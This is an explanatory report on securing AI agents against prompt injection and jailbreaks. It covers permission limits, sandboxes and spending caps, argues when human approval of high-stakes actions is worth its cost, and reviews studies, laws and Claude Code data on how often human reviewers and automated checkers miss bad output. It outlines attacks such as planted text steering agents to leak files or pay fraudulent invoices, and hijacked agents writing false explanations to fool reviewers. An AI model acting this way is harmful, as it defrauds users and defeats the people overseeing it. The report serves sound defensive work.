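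An email assistant loses little from a fixed plan, because the user usually knows which actions they want. A coding agent loses much more. The safest design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues considered shows the agent only a strictly formatted description of outside code, with names limited to perhaps 30 characters, so it can't read the explanations and examples that programmers normally rely on. The researchers doubt that anyone can yet secure a general-purpose agent, and recommend building agents for particular jobs and combining several design patterns.

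### Least privilege, sandboxes, caps and reversible actions

Some limits suit almost any agent design. One is least privilege, which means giving the agent only the access it needs for the current job. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that a booking assistant looking for a free hour should see when the user is busy but not the appointment descriptions, where someone could have planted instructions. A standard command for finding files can also run code on the files it finds, so they would replace it with a tool that only searches.

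Designers have to consider what an agent's tools can do together, because small permissions can combine in unexpected ways. For example, even if an agent can only find and move files, planted text could make it find confidential files and move them to a public folder.

A sandbox is a closed environment in which an agent can run code without reaching the rest of the system. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply one to an agent that answers questions about a company's databases by writing and running code. They judge that the sandbox would not make the agent less useful and would stop malicious code from damaging the company's live systems or sending data to outside servers. The sandbox would not stop leaks through the agent's answers, because the agent needs the data inside it to do its job.

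A spending cap works best when the payment service enforces it, because a deceived agent then can't raise it. It limits losses but may not prevent them. A company that lets its agent spend $100 a day would still have paid the $3 that Zscaler's fake documentation site requested. A cap on each payment is weaker than a daily cap, because an attacker can ask for many small payments.

Designers can also make mistakes easier to undo. An agent can save an email as a draft, move a file to a recycle bin instead of erasing it, or schedule a payment for the next day. These measures help only if someone notices the problem in time. They can't reverse the leak of a password or a medical record, because the attacker has already seen it.

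Companies use some limits of this kind, such as the options Microsoft added to Copilot after EchoLeak. But AgentDojo and the other benchmarks described above use simulated tasks, so their results don't show how well caps, sandboxes or fixed plans would work in commercial agents, or how often companies would relax the ones that got in the way.

### What these limits leave open

Rules about tool use do little against a user who jailbreaks a chatbot for information, because the harm is in the answer and the chatbot has to be allowed to answer. A narrow product can restrict what the answers contain. For example, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a chatbot that responds to questions about a medicine only by highlighting passages in the official leaflet, so it can't produce instructions for a weapon. A general assistant can't work this way, because people use it to write things that no approved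 document contains.

These limits also don't ensure that an answer is true. A manipulative question could still get the leaflet chatbot to leave out a warning about who shouldn't take the medicine. Every passage on the screen would be genuine, but the patient would get dangerous advice. If someone has put a false test result in a patient's file, a model without tools will still read it, and the diagnosis may be wrong even though the software correctly labels the result as coming from the file. Labels only record where information came from, and a hospital can't solve the problem by blocking its own patient records.

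Someone also has to write the rules, and *SPA* (2026) notes that when a system relies on separate rules for each tool, its security depends on those rules being correct and complete. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he finds such policies hard to write and is nervous about asking ordinary users to write them. Software might eventually generate the policies, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) says that generating ones that are both minimal and verifiable still needs research.

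Even good limits block some legitimate actions. *Bounded Agents* (2026) tested one set of limits on AgentDojo, first refusing every action that needed approval and then simulating a person who approved such actions. Even with the simulated approvals, the limits reduced usefulness by 8.6 percentage points.

If Bob changes jobs and asks for his document from a new address, CaMeL will stop the email because the address isn't on the trusted list, just as it would stop an email to an attacker. The labels can't show whether the new address belongs to Bob, so a person has to check and decide whether to send the document.

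## The argument for human approval of high-stakes output

Human approval means that a person reviews output before it takes effect and decides whether to allow it. For example, when a software rule stops an email to Bob's new address, the user can phone Bob and ask whether the address is his. The argument for approval concerns high-stakes output, meaning an answer or action whose failure would cause serious harm or be impossible to undo. Approval works against an attack only if the approver wants the attack to fail, so the right approver depends on the kind of attack.

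### Who the human is

In a prompt injection attack, the user can usually be the one who approves the action, because the attacker is a third party and the user would be harmed if the agent obeyed the planted text. For example, before an assistant sends a file, it can show the user the file and the recipient and wait for a decision.

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and will approve whatever the attack produces, so an employee of the model's provider or of the business that operates the product has to decide instead. This is manageable for the car seller's chatbot, because a sales manager can decide whether to approve each quote below a set price.

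Human approval is much harder for a general chatbot. If a classifier flagged 500 requests a day, reviewing them at five minutes each would take about 42 hours of staff time a day, which is work for five or six people. But users would wait much longer for some answers, and staff would read private conversations. A jailbreak that fooled the classifier would also never reach the reviewers. Providers can instead approve people, as Anthropic plans to do with its programmes for trusted researchers.

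A third case is a doctor or lawyer who relies on a model's answer. The model takes no action that software could hold back, and the harm comes when the professional acts on the answer. The doctor is both the user and the reviewer, and a false test result planted in a patient's file could mislead both the doctor and the model. New California laws protect the professional's role. PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* reports that one law bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment. ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026) reports that another bars lawyers from delegating core work entirely to AI.

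### Approval, supervision and later review

With approval, the system does not act until a person agrees, so a reviewer who never responds causes a delay rather than a loss. With supervision, the system runs while a person watches and can interrupt it, so the action goes ahead if the supervisor looks away. Supervision suits long jobs in which harm builds up gradually, such as copying thousands of files, but it is little use for a payment that takes less than a second.

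A person who reviews records of the system's actions afterwards may be able to restore a deleted file or ban an account, but can't take back a leaked password. David C advises operators to log enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output. Attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works, so he suggests looking for failed tool calls, which may reveal an early attempt. A review that comes too late to stop one attack can therefore still prevent later ones.

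### The argument in five premises

The argument for approval before high-stakes output takes effect has five premises:

1. Some attacks will succeed after testing.
2. For some outputs, even rare success is unacceptable.
3. A person's errors are partly independent of the model's.
4. No cheaper safeguard does the same work.
5. Approval costs less than the harm it prevents.

The premise about unacceptable risk matters to people who think some harms should stay below a fixed limit whatever it costs. A company that only compares costs with benefits doesn't need that premise.

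#### Some attacks will succeed after testing

The best models now resist nearly every attack in some tests, and there are few recorded incidents of prompt injection. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) published a new list of the ten main risks of language model applications in August 2026. Practitioners voted prompt injection the greatest risk, but it would not have made the list if the ranking had used only recorded incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026).

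According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), OWASP combined its evidence by giving the vote three quarters of the weight and a set of 7,714 incidents one quarter. OWASP attributes the small number of clear injection cases in public databases to how hard security teams fight injection. This is plausible, but a low count could also mean that few criminals are trying or that victims don't notice.

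None of these explanations implies that attacks have stopped working, and attackers who adapt have repeatedly beaten defences that passed their tests. The premise is therefore well supported, but it doesn't establish how often attacks will succeed, and whether approval is worth the burden depends partly on that rate.

#### Even rare success can be unacceptable

A hospital might reasonably refuse to let an agent change drug doses if an attacker caused even a few changes in a million. Requiring human approval may not reduce that risk enough, because reviewers miss some attacks. Suppose the hospital can tolerate one successful attack per million actions and expects ten. A reviewer who catches half of them leaves five, and would have to catch 90% to bring the risk down to the limit.

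David C's advice for such cases is to consider not using a language model at all. This is a serious objection to relying on approval, because it means that a mediocre reviewer can make a use acceptable only if its risk is already close to the limit.

One reply is to give the person more of the work. A pharmacist could calculate each dose from the original records and use the model's answer only as a comparison. The pharmacist then doesn't depend on the model being right, although the hospital saves less time. The risk of using the model should also be judged against the risk of the existing process, since people fall for fraudulent emails and misread records without AI. If the risk is still too high, it is better to follow David C's advice and leave the model out.

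#### A person's errors are partly independent

A reviewer adds protection by catching attacks that have fooled the model. If 1% of attacks fool the model and the reviewer misses half of those, 0.5% of attacks get through. But if attacks that fool the model also tend to fool people, the reviewer might miss 90% of them, and 0.9% would get through.

People and models differ in ways that are useful for oversight. Hidden text on a web page can redirect a model without affecting a person who looks at the page. A string of odd characters that defeats a classifier is unlikely to persuade a manager to pay an invoice. People also know things that are not in the model's context, for example that the company has never bought anything from the supplier named on the invoice.

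However, attackers can target the reviewer as well as the model. OWASP's separate list of risks for agents includes "human-agent trust exploitation". Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* describes this as using deception, emotional manipulation or fake explanations to get people to approve unsafe or fraudulent actions. A hijacked agent may write the explanation that the reviewer reads. If it describes a transfer to a thief as payment of an overdue invoice, a reviewer with no other information has little reason to object.

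Designers can reduce this dependence by having software take the amount and account number directly from the pending payment and display them beside the supplier's usual account, so the reviewer doesn't have to trust the agent's summary. For a large payment, the reviewer can phone the supplier on a number the company already had. These checks make the reviewer's judgement more independent, but they make the review take longer. Only measurements of reviewers at work can show how much of that independence remains in practice.

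#### No cheaper safeguard does the same work

A second model can check each action for less than a cent, and it doesn't get tired or bored. If it comes from another company and receives different information, its errors may be partly independent of the first model's. For routine output, it could easily provide more protection per dollar than a human reviewer.

A second model is still vulnerable to the kind of automated search that the UK AI Security Institute used against commercial classifiers. An attacker could not submit hundreds of thousands of attempts to a human reviewer without being noticed. Some attacks also work on several models, so adding a model may remove less risk than one would expect from testing it alone.

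A software rule applies whatever an attacker writes, and it doesn't depend on anyone staying alert. Where a rule can separate permitted actions from forbidden ones, it is usually better than a human reviewer. But a reviewer can make checks that a rule can't, such as phoning someone to confirm their new address.

The premise therefore holds only for high-stakes decisions that less demanding safeguards cannot handle, especially those that require someone to check facts outside the system or choose between competing interests.

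### What a review is worth

The value of a review depends on how much harm it prevents:

> value of reviewing one action = share of actions attacked × share of attacks that succeed × share of those the reviewer catches × cost of a failure

Suppose attackers target one action in 1,000, 1% of their attacks succeed, and a reviewer catches half of the successful ones. If a failure costs $1,000,000, each review is worth:

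> 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $5

If a failure costs $1,000, the same review is worth half a cent. A reviewer who earns $60 an hour and spends one minute on each action costs $1 per action, so review is worthwhile only if a failure would cost more than $200,000.

Reviewers also stop some harmless actions. If a reviewer wrongly blocks one in 100 and each mistake costs $20, this adds 20 cents to the average cost of a review. The loss from a failure then has to exceed $240,000 to justify the review.

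#### Choosing which actions to review

The table applies the formula to five imaginary actions. In each case, 1% of attacks would succeed without review, and the reviewer catches half of those.

| Action | Share attacked | Cost of a failure | Value of one review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise a web page | 1 in 1,000 | $100 | 0.05 cents |
| Pay a known supplier's invoice | 1 in 1,000 | $2,000 | 1 cent |
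| Run the payroll from internal records | 1 in 1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | 0.5 cents |
| Change a supplier's bank details after an email | 1 in 100 | $200,000 | $10 |
| Delete a customer database with no backup | 1 in 1,000 | $5,000,000 | $25 |

At $1 per review, only the last two actions are worth reviewing. The payroll run involves far more money than the change of bank details, but it uses almost no text from strangers, so an attacker has few ways to influence it. A company that chose which actions to review only by their value would miss this difference.

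Cheaper safeguards reduce the value of human review because they leave fewer attacks for a person to catch. In the $5 example, a second model that stops 80% of the otherwise successful attacks lowers that value to $1, assuming the reviewer still catches half of the rest.

The second model can also select which actions a person reviews. Suppose a failure costs $10,000, so reviewing every action is worth only 5 cents per action. If the model flags 1% of actions and these include 80% of the successful attacks, reviewing a flagged action is worth $4. This makes review affordable for smaller losses, but the other 20% of successful attacks take effect without review.

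#### What the simple calculation leaves out

Nobody knows precisely how often attacks occur or how often they succeed, and errors in the two estimates multiply. If attacks are ten times as common as the company thinks and ten times as likely to succeed, a review that seemed worth $5 is worth $500. Attackers may also concentrate on the actions with the largest losses, so an average attack rate for the whole company would be too low for those actions.

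A rejected action should start an investigation, because an attacker who isn't blocked can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of fooling the model, an attacker needs about 460 attempts for a 99% chance of success. A reviewer who catches half of the attempts that fool the model, but does nothing more, only raises this to about 920. If the company instead blocks the attacker permanently after the first rejection, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding falls to about 50%, because the reviewer has an even chance of catching the first attempt that fools the model.

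Review also catches mistakes that no attacker caused. Suppose the agent makes a $1,000,000 mistake once in 10,000 actions and a reviewer catches half of these mistakes too. Review is then worth another $50 per action, ten times its value against attacks in the original example. OWASP's incident data suggests that companies may underrate this benefit. Practitioners ranked misinformation near the bottom in their vote, but it ranks near the top in recorded incidents, as Invicti explains. An agent that relies on a confident wrong answer can take a wrong action.

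Speed is the main practical objection to approval. A company whose agents take 100,000 actions a day would need more than 200 people to review each one for a minute. If only one action in 1,000 needs approval, one person can do the work in under two hours. But this selection doesn't help if the important actions can't wait. An agent that disconnects computers during a cyberattack may do more good by acting at once than by waiting for a manager. The operator can instead limit which computers it may disconnect and have a supervisor reverse any mistakes.

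When a company decides which actions a person must review, it should count the harm a failure would do to everyone affected, but it may count only its own losses. If an agent leaks patients' records, much of the harm falls on the patients. A company that ignores that harm will review too few actions even if it calculates correctly, which gives lawmakers a reason to require oversight.

### Accountability as a separate reason

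Some people want a human to make important decisions even if a model would make fewer mistakes. An employee who loses a job can ask a manager for reasons and challenge them, and the manager can be fired or taken to court for acting improperly. A model can produce an explanation, but it can't be penalized if the explanation is false. This argument doesn't depend on the rate of attacks or on how many bad decisions the reviewer catches.

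A company could use the reviewer as someone to blame. If an employee has to approve 400 actions a day, with no time to examine them and no real power to refuse, the company that designed the process should answer for the result, not the employee. Accountability is a reason to require human approval only if the reviewer has enough time, information and authority to make a different decision.

Human oversight doesn't always require approval in advance. A named manager can be responsible for an agent's routine purchases and check them each month. Prior approval matters more when a decision changes someone's life and a later apology wouldn't repair the damage. A dismissed employee, for example, may lose income and health insurance before anyone hears an appeal.

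### What law and guidance require

#### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The main European rule on human oversight is Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which applies to systems the Act classifies as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Oversight must aim to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the developer has met the Act's other requirements. The argument for human approval is similar, since it starts from the risk that remains after testing and other safeguards.

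Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and notice when something has gone wrong. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output and stop the system safely. The article requires developers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not generally require a person to approve each output. The oversight measures it requires must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context, so supervision may be enough for some uses. However, for certain systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before the organisation using the system acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control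 and asylum.

A second reviewer usually adds less protection than the first. If each reviewer independently misses half of the successful attacks, a quarter of those attacks get past both. In the $5 example, the first review is worth $5 and the second adds only $2.50. The second may add even less if the reviewers discuss the case before deciding, so it is important to require that they check separately.

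The EU has postponed these duties. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include employment and education. The date is 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk under Annex I, which covers regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, Article 14 indicates what the EU will require but doesn't bind companies.

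#### California's law on firing and discipline

On 30 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act, which bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone from 1 July 2027. The law covers language models and other software that produces a score, classification or recommendation used in such decisions.

The full text of *SB 947* (GovBuddy, 2026) requires a person to corroborate a decision if the employer relies primarily on an automated system's output. The employer may not use the output if nobody can corroborate it or if the reviewer finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on an automated system and that a person reviewed the decision, and must provide contact details for someone who can give more information. These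 duties to the employee help hold the employer accountable even when the decision is correct.

The reviewer may corroborate the decision with personnel files, interviews or the employee's work, but the law also lets them use the same data the system used, which could make the check much weaker. If someone has planted false complaints in an employee's file, a reviewer who reads only those complaints may reach the same wrong conclusion as the model. Talking to the employee or the supposed complainants would be a more independent check.

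Employers may also dispute when the duty to corroborate applies. National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (2026) notes that the law doesn't define "primarily relies" and expects litigation over the term. In a case about these requirements, once someone shows that the employer used an automated system for the decision, the employer must prove that it complied or did not primarily rely on the system. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, which is small for a large company, though a lawsuit could cost much more.

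The law is narrower than a bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025. It doesn't cover hiring, and a union agreement that meets certain conditions can waive its protections. ITPro reports that its sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, defended it mainly as protection against errors, bias and misjudgements. The reviewer's duty to reject misleading output applies whether a mistake or an attack caused it, although McNerney was not responding to prompt injection.

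#### OWASP's advice

OWASP's advice is voluntary and deals directly with attacks. It mainly recommends assuming that someone will eventually fool the model and limiting what can happen when they do. Ways to do this include requiring human approval, removing unnecessary tools and restricting permissions. Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) says the guidance calls for human approval of sensitive, irreversible operations.

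The security company Citadelo's checklist in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) recommends human confirmation before an agent sends or deletes something, makes a payment, deploys code or changes permissions. Citadelo's example of excessive power is a tool that summarises email but can also send messages without asking the user. The tool doesn't need to send messages, so removing that ability would be safer than asking for approval.

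A list of action types is easy to apply but can require approval for far too many actions. An assistant that asks before sending every email will interrupt its user for a lunch invitation to a colleague as well as for a confidential contract going to a stranger, even though the chance of an attack and the harm from a mistake are very different in the two cases. A company could use Citadelo's list to identify actions that might need approval, then require it only when the recipient is new, the attachment is confidential or the payment is unusually large.

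## How well human reviewers catch bad output

In experiments, the share of bad output that human reviewers catch has ranged from about one in seven to all of it.

Two tendencies make reviewers worse at catching bad output. One is automation bias, which means accepting a machine's advice despite other evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, reports that researchers first described this bias in aviation. The other is approval fatigue, which means agreeing to requests out of habit after a system has asked too many times. A person with automation bias may examine the output and still trust it too much, whereas a tired approver may not examine it at all. A warning on the screen could help the person with automation bias, but the tired approver might not notice it.

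### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Medicine has some of the best evidence on automation bias, because researchers can put a known error into a model's advice and then score the doctor's answer.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which wrong advice from a language model lowered doctors' diagnostic scores. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and was free to consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of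 8.3 to 19.7.

About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The scores also average all six cases, only three of which were altered. If the errors lowered scores only in the altered cases, the loss in those cases was about 28 points.

The comparison group had good advice rather than none, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice is worse than no advice. Another experiment suggests that it is. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that 223 health professionals were significantly less accurate when given wrong AI recommendations than when unaided.

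Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by bad output. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When suggestions were wrong rather than correct, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers invented the suggestions and made errors far more common than a hospital would accept, so these figures don't predict how often a real product would mislead radiologists.

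Other studies have found much less harm. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the AI system was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and a pathologist clearly did harm by adopting its error in only 12 of those 120 cases. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial with real patients in which doctors' notes showed no sign that they had copied the model's assessments, though the trial did not plant errors to test whether doctors would catch them.

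The difference may be partly due to how easily the reviewer can check the output. A doctor who was at the appointment knows what the patient said and can recognise a wrong word in the notes. An omission is harder to spot because nothing on the page looks wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to a model more as its output becomes harder to verify. But reviewers can still make mistakes with the evidence in view, as the radiologists did when they rated mammograms wrongly.

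#### Reasons and sources can mislead too

Developers often show explanations or sources to make output easier to check. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of citations. Forty-six doctors each answered 16 questions about skin disease. They first recorded their own answers, then saw a model's answer with its sources, rated whether the sources supported it, and gave a final answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong.

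When a doctor was right at first and the model was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer 64.6% of the time. Doctors did so in 8 of 23 cases when they thought at least one source supported the model's answer, and in 23 of 25 when they thought none did. These groups are small, and doctors who already found the model convincing may have been readier to think its sources supported it. Still, the result is worrying for systems that read outside documents, because an attacker can plant a false document that looks like a supporting source.

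### Whether a person and a model do better together

A reviewer who misses many errors could still improve the final result. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were mainly in decision tasks. Combinations did better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

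Medical trials show a similar pattern. In a 2024 trial with 50 doctors, those with a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. *AI Consilium* reports that in a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI did improve doctors' diagnoses, but the doctors who used it weren't automatically better than AI alone.

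These results are strong evidence against asking people to second-guess a model that is more accurate than they are, but weaker evidence against using human approval as a defence. The experiments measure average accuracy on ordinary cases, while an approver's job is to stop a few disastrous ones. A successful attack also makes the model temporarily much less reliable than a person who has not been fooled, and Vaccaro and colleagues found that people help when they are more reliable than the model. However, the person doesn't know when this has happened.

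### People who supervise agents

Someone reviewing an agent, unlike someone reviewing a diagnosis, has to judge many actions, most of them harmless. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email and travel. Eleven of the agent's 18 actions were necessary for the user's tasks. The other seven, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond those tasks.

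| How the participants controlled the agent | Participants | Average requests for approval | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model allowed eight actions and referred the other ten | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Set four rules in advance | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% |

Some of these misses may have been deliberate. Of the 34 participants who reviewed every action, 30 let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many users might welcome. This group blocked about 68% of the other actions they were meant to block.

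The participants who set rules did worst, but their rules rarely let an action through automatically. For 114 of the 140 rules, they chose to have the agent ask them each time. They then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions it asked about. All three groups reported a high sense of control.

A reviewer's confidence or sense of control is a poor sign that a review worked. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing a coding agent. They ran tests and inspected its output, but didn't produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. Their confidence was about the same in every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely.

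A full record of an agent's work doesn't ensure that reviewers catch its errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people missed small but consequential errors in a long log of a computer-using agent's steps. In an experiment on manipulative websites, reported in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), each participant did eight tasks alone and eight while supervising an agent. Supervising narrowed their attention to the path the agent was taking, so they could miss a problem elsewhere on the screen.

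People did much better in a test involving prompt injection. *VerificAgent* (2025) describes 60 attempts to plant harmful rules in an agent's memory. Thirteen got past two automated checks, and human reviewers removed all 13. With so few cases, the true catch rate could be as low as 79%. The task also suited people unusually well because each harmful rule was a short sentence in plain English, such as an instruction never to ask before deleting old versions of files.

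### Permission prompts in coding agents

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an earlier figure of 93%. Anthropic sees these rates as a sign that many people approve by reflex.

A high approval rate alone doesn't prove that reviewers miss bad output. If one action in 10,000 is malicious, a perfect reviewer blocks it and approves the other 99.99%, a higher rate than that of Claude Code's users. Someone who approves every prompt without reading it stops no attacks, but their approval rate is only 0.01 percentage points higher than the perfect reviewer's.

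Users may also check the agent's work at stages other than command approval. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, so they are willing to refuse. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, who set limits before a run, agreed plans with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the results. A developer who intends to read the finished code has little reason to study every command. Relying on that later review is sensible for a file change that the developer can undo, but not for a command that deletes a live database.

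#### The planted command

A test can distinguish careful reviewers from careless ones only if it includes something they should refuse. Anthropic ran such a test on 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through each coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect because only the text had changed.

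The testers refused the commands 13.6% of the time. Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with growing approval fatigue. An automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length.

Anthropic designed the study and sells the checker. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files were at risk. But Anthropic deliberately made the danger obvious, while a real attacker would try to make the command look routine, so the catch rate for well-disguised attacks could be even lower.

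#### What Anthropic changed

Many Claude Code users had turned off at least some of the prompts that ask them to approve an action. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed.

In March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode, which replaces most prompts with the automated checker. The agent can read files and edit the current project without a check, and the checker examines riskier actions before they run. When the checker blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions again. On August 14, auto mode became the default for new sessions on most non-enterprise plans.

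In an early evaluation, the checker blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had exceeded its instructions. Anthropic concluded that auto mode would be better for people who had switched off permission checks, but arguably worse for people who carefully approved every action.

In a study Anthropic commissioned, Trajectory Labs tested automated approval as a defense against prompt injection. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Codex's automated review. None of 720 attacks succeeded against any of three recent Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on Claude models without the automated checker succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so the checker had little to stop. The study didn't include human approval, so it doesn't show how human reviewers would have compared.

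Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Its evidence supports replacing a long stream of routine prompts, but Anthropic didn't test how well an engineer reviews one important change with time to think.

### When attacks are rare

Rare attacks cause the same problem for human reviewers as for classifiers. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and one is malicious. The reviewer catches 60% of attacks and wrongly stops 1% of harmless actions:

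> real catches = 1 × 0.60 = 0.6
>
> false alarms = 9,999 × 0.01 ≈ 100

The reviewer raises about 167 false alarms for every bad output they catch. Someone has to investigate each alarm, and a reviewer whose suspicions are nearly always wrong may start to ignore them.

The false alarm rate assumed in the example is probably too low. Participants in Yan's study who had to approve each action caught 59.6% of the unrequested actions, close to the example's 60%, but they also stopped 5.9% of the actions the user's tasks required. At that rate, 10,000 actions would produce about 590 false alarms.

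Reviewers have far fewer actions to check if software first selects the ones that need a person. Suppose a checker flags 0.4% of harmless actions and misses 17% of attacks, as Anthropic's did in its early evaluation. If there are 10,000 harmless actions and one malicious one, about 40 of the harmless actions reach the reviewer, and the malicious one has an 83% chance of reaching them.

| What the reviewer sees | Actions to review | Harmless actions wrongly stopped | Real catches | False alarms |
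|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 10,000 | 1% | 0.6 | 100 |
| Every action | 10,000 | 5.9% | 0.6 | 590 |
| Flagged actions only | About 41 | 1% | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Flagged actions only | About 41 | 25% | 0.5 | 10 |

The last row is more realistic for flagged actions. Harmless actions that a checker wrongly flags tend to look suspicious to people too, so a reviewer will wrongly stop more than 1% of them. Even so, reviewing only flagged actions cuts false alarms by 90%, with only about 0.1 fewer real catches. At one minute per action, review time falls from 167 hours to about 40 minutes, so reviewers can spend much longer on each flagged action.

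### Green's criticism of oversight rules

Ben Green argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm when people can't provide it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and concluded that they rely on people to do things that, according to the evidence, they mostly can't do. The rules then make it easier to justify using a flawed system, because a person is supposedly there to correct it. When the system fails, the blame can fall on that person rather than on the agency that chose it or the company that built it.

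The first part of this criticism fits Claude Code rather well. When Anthropic introduced auto mode in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), it still described asking for approval of every file change and command as "a safe default". Less than five months later, it published the experiment in which people missed more than 86% of dangerous commands.

A reviewer who stops only 13.6% of attacks is still better than none if nothing else changes. But if a company, reassured by the reviewer, lets its agent take twice as many dangerous actions, and attackers target the same share of them, successful attacks rise by about 73%. Green is concerned about this kind of effect, and a reviewer's catch rate alone doesn't rule it out.

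A better reply is that his evidence comes largely from a different kind of decision. Government algorithms often predict what someone will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, and an official cannot look up the answer. Someone approving a payment can check whether the account belongs to the supplier. But the doctors in the trials followed bad advice even though their cases also had correct answers, so the reply holds only if the reviewer has a practical way to find the answer and uses it.

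Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm, show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and submit both for public review. He doesn't conclude that governments should simply remove people. A company could likewise measure how well its reviewers perform before relying on their approval. Publishing the results would also make it harder to shift blame onto individual reviewers, because a company that knows its reviewers miss most dangerous commands can't reasonably treat one missed command as the personal failure of whoever approved it.

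### Designs that help reviewers

The best evidence for asking reviewers to approve fewer actions is that their catch rate fell from 17% to 5% over a long session. In Yan's study, however, a model cut the number of prompts from 18 to ten and still showed people every unrequested action, but they blocked slightly fewer of these actions than when they saw all 18 prompts. Eighteen prompts may be too few to cause much fatigue, so the benefit may appear only in longer sessions. Like OWASP, *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends confirmation for irreversible actions. It also recommends confirmation for ambiguous and out-of-scope actions, but doesn't measure the effect.

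A compromised model may write the description that the reviewer reads, so software outside the model's control should show the actual action and its recipient. Anthropic applies the same principle to its automated checker, which receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations or the documents it has read. When Anthropic included that text, the checker became worse at spotting actions that exceeded the user's instructions. Nobody has shown that human reviewers would benefit as much from this approach, but they have the same reason to distrust the agent's account.

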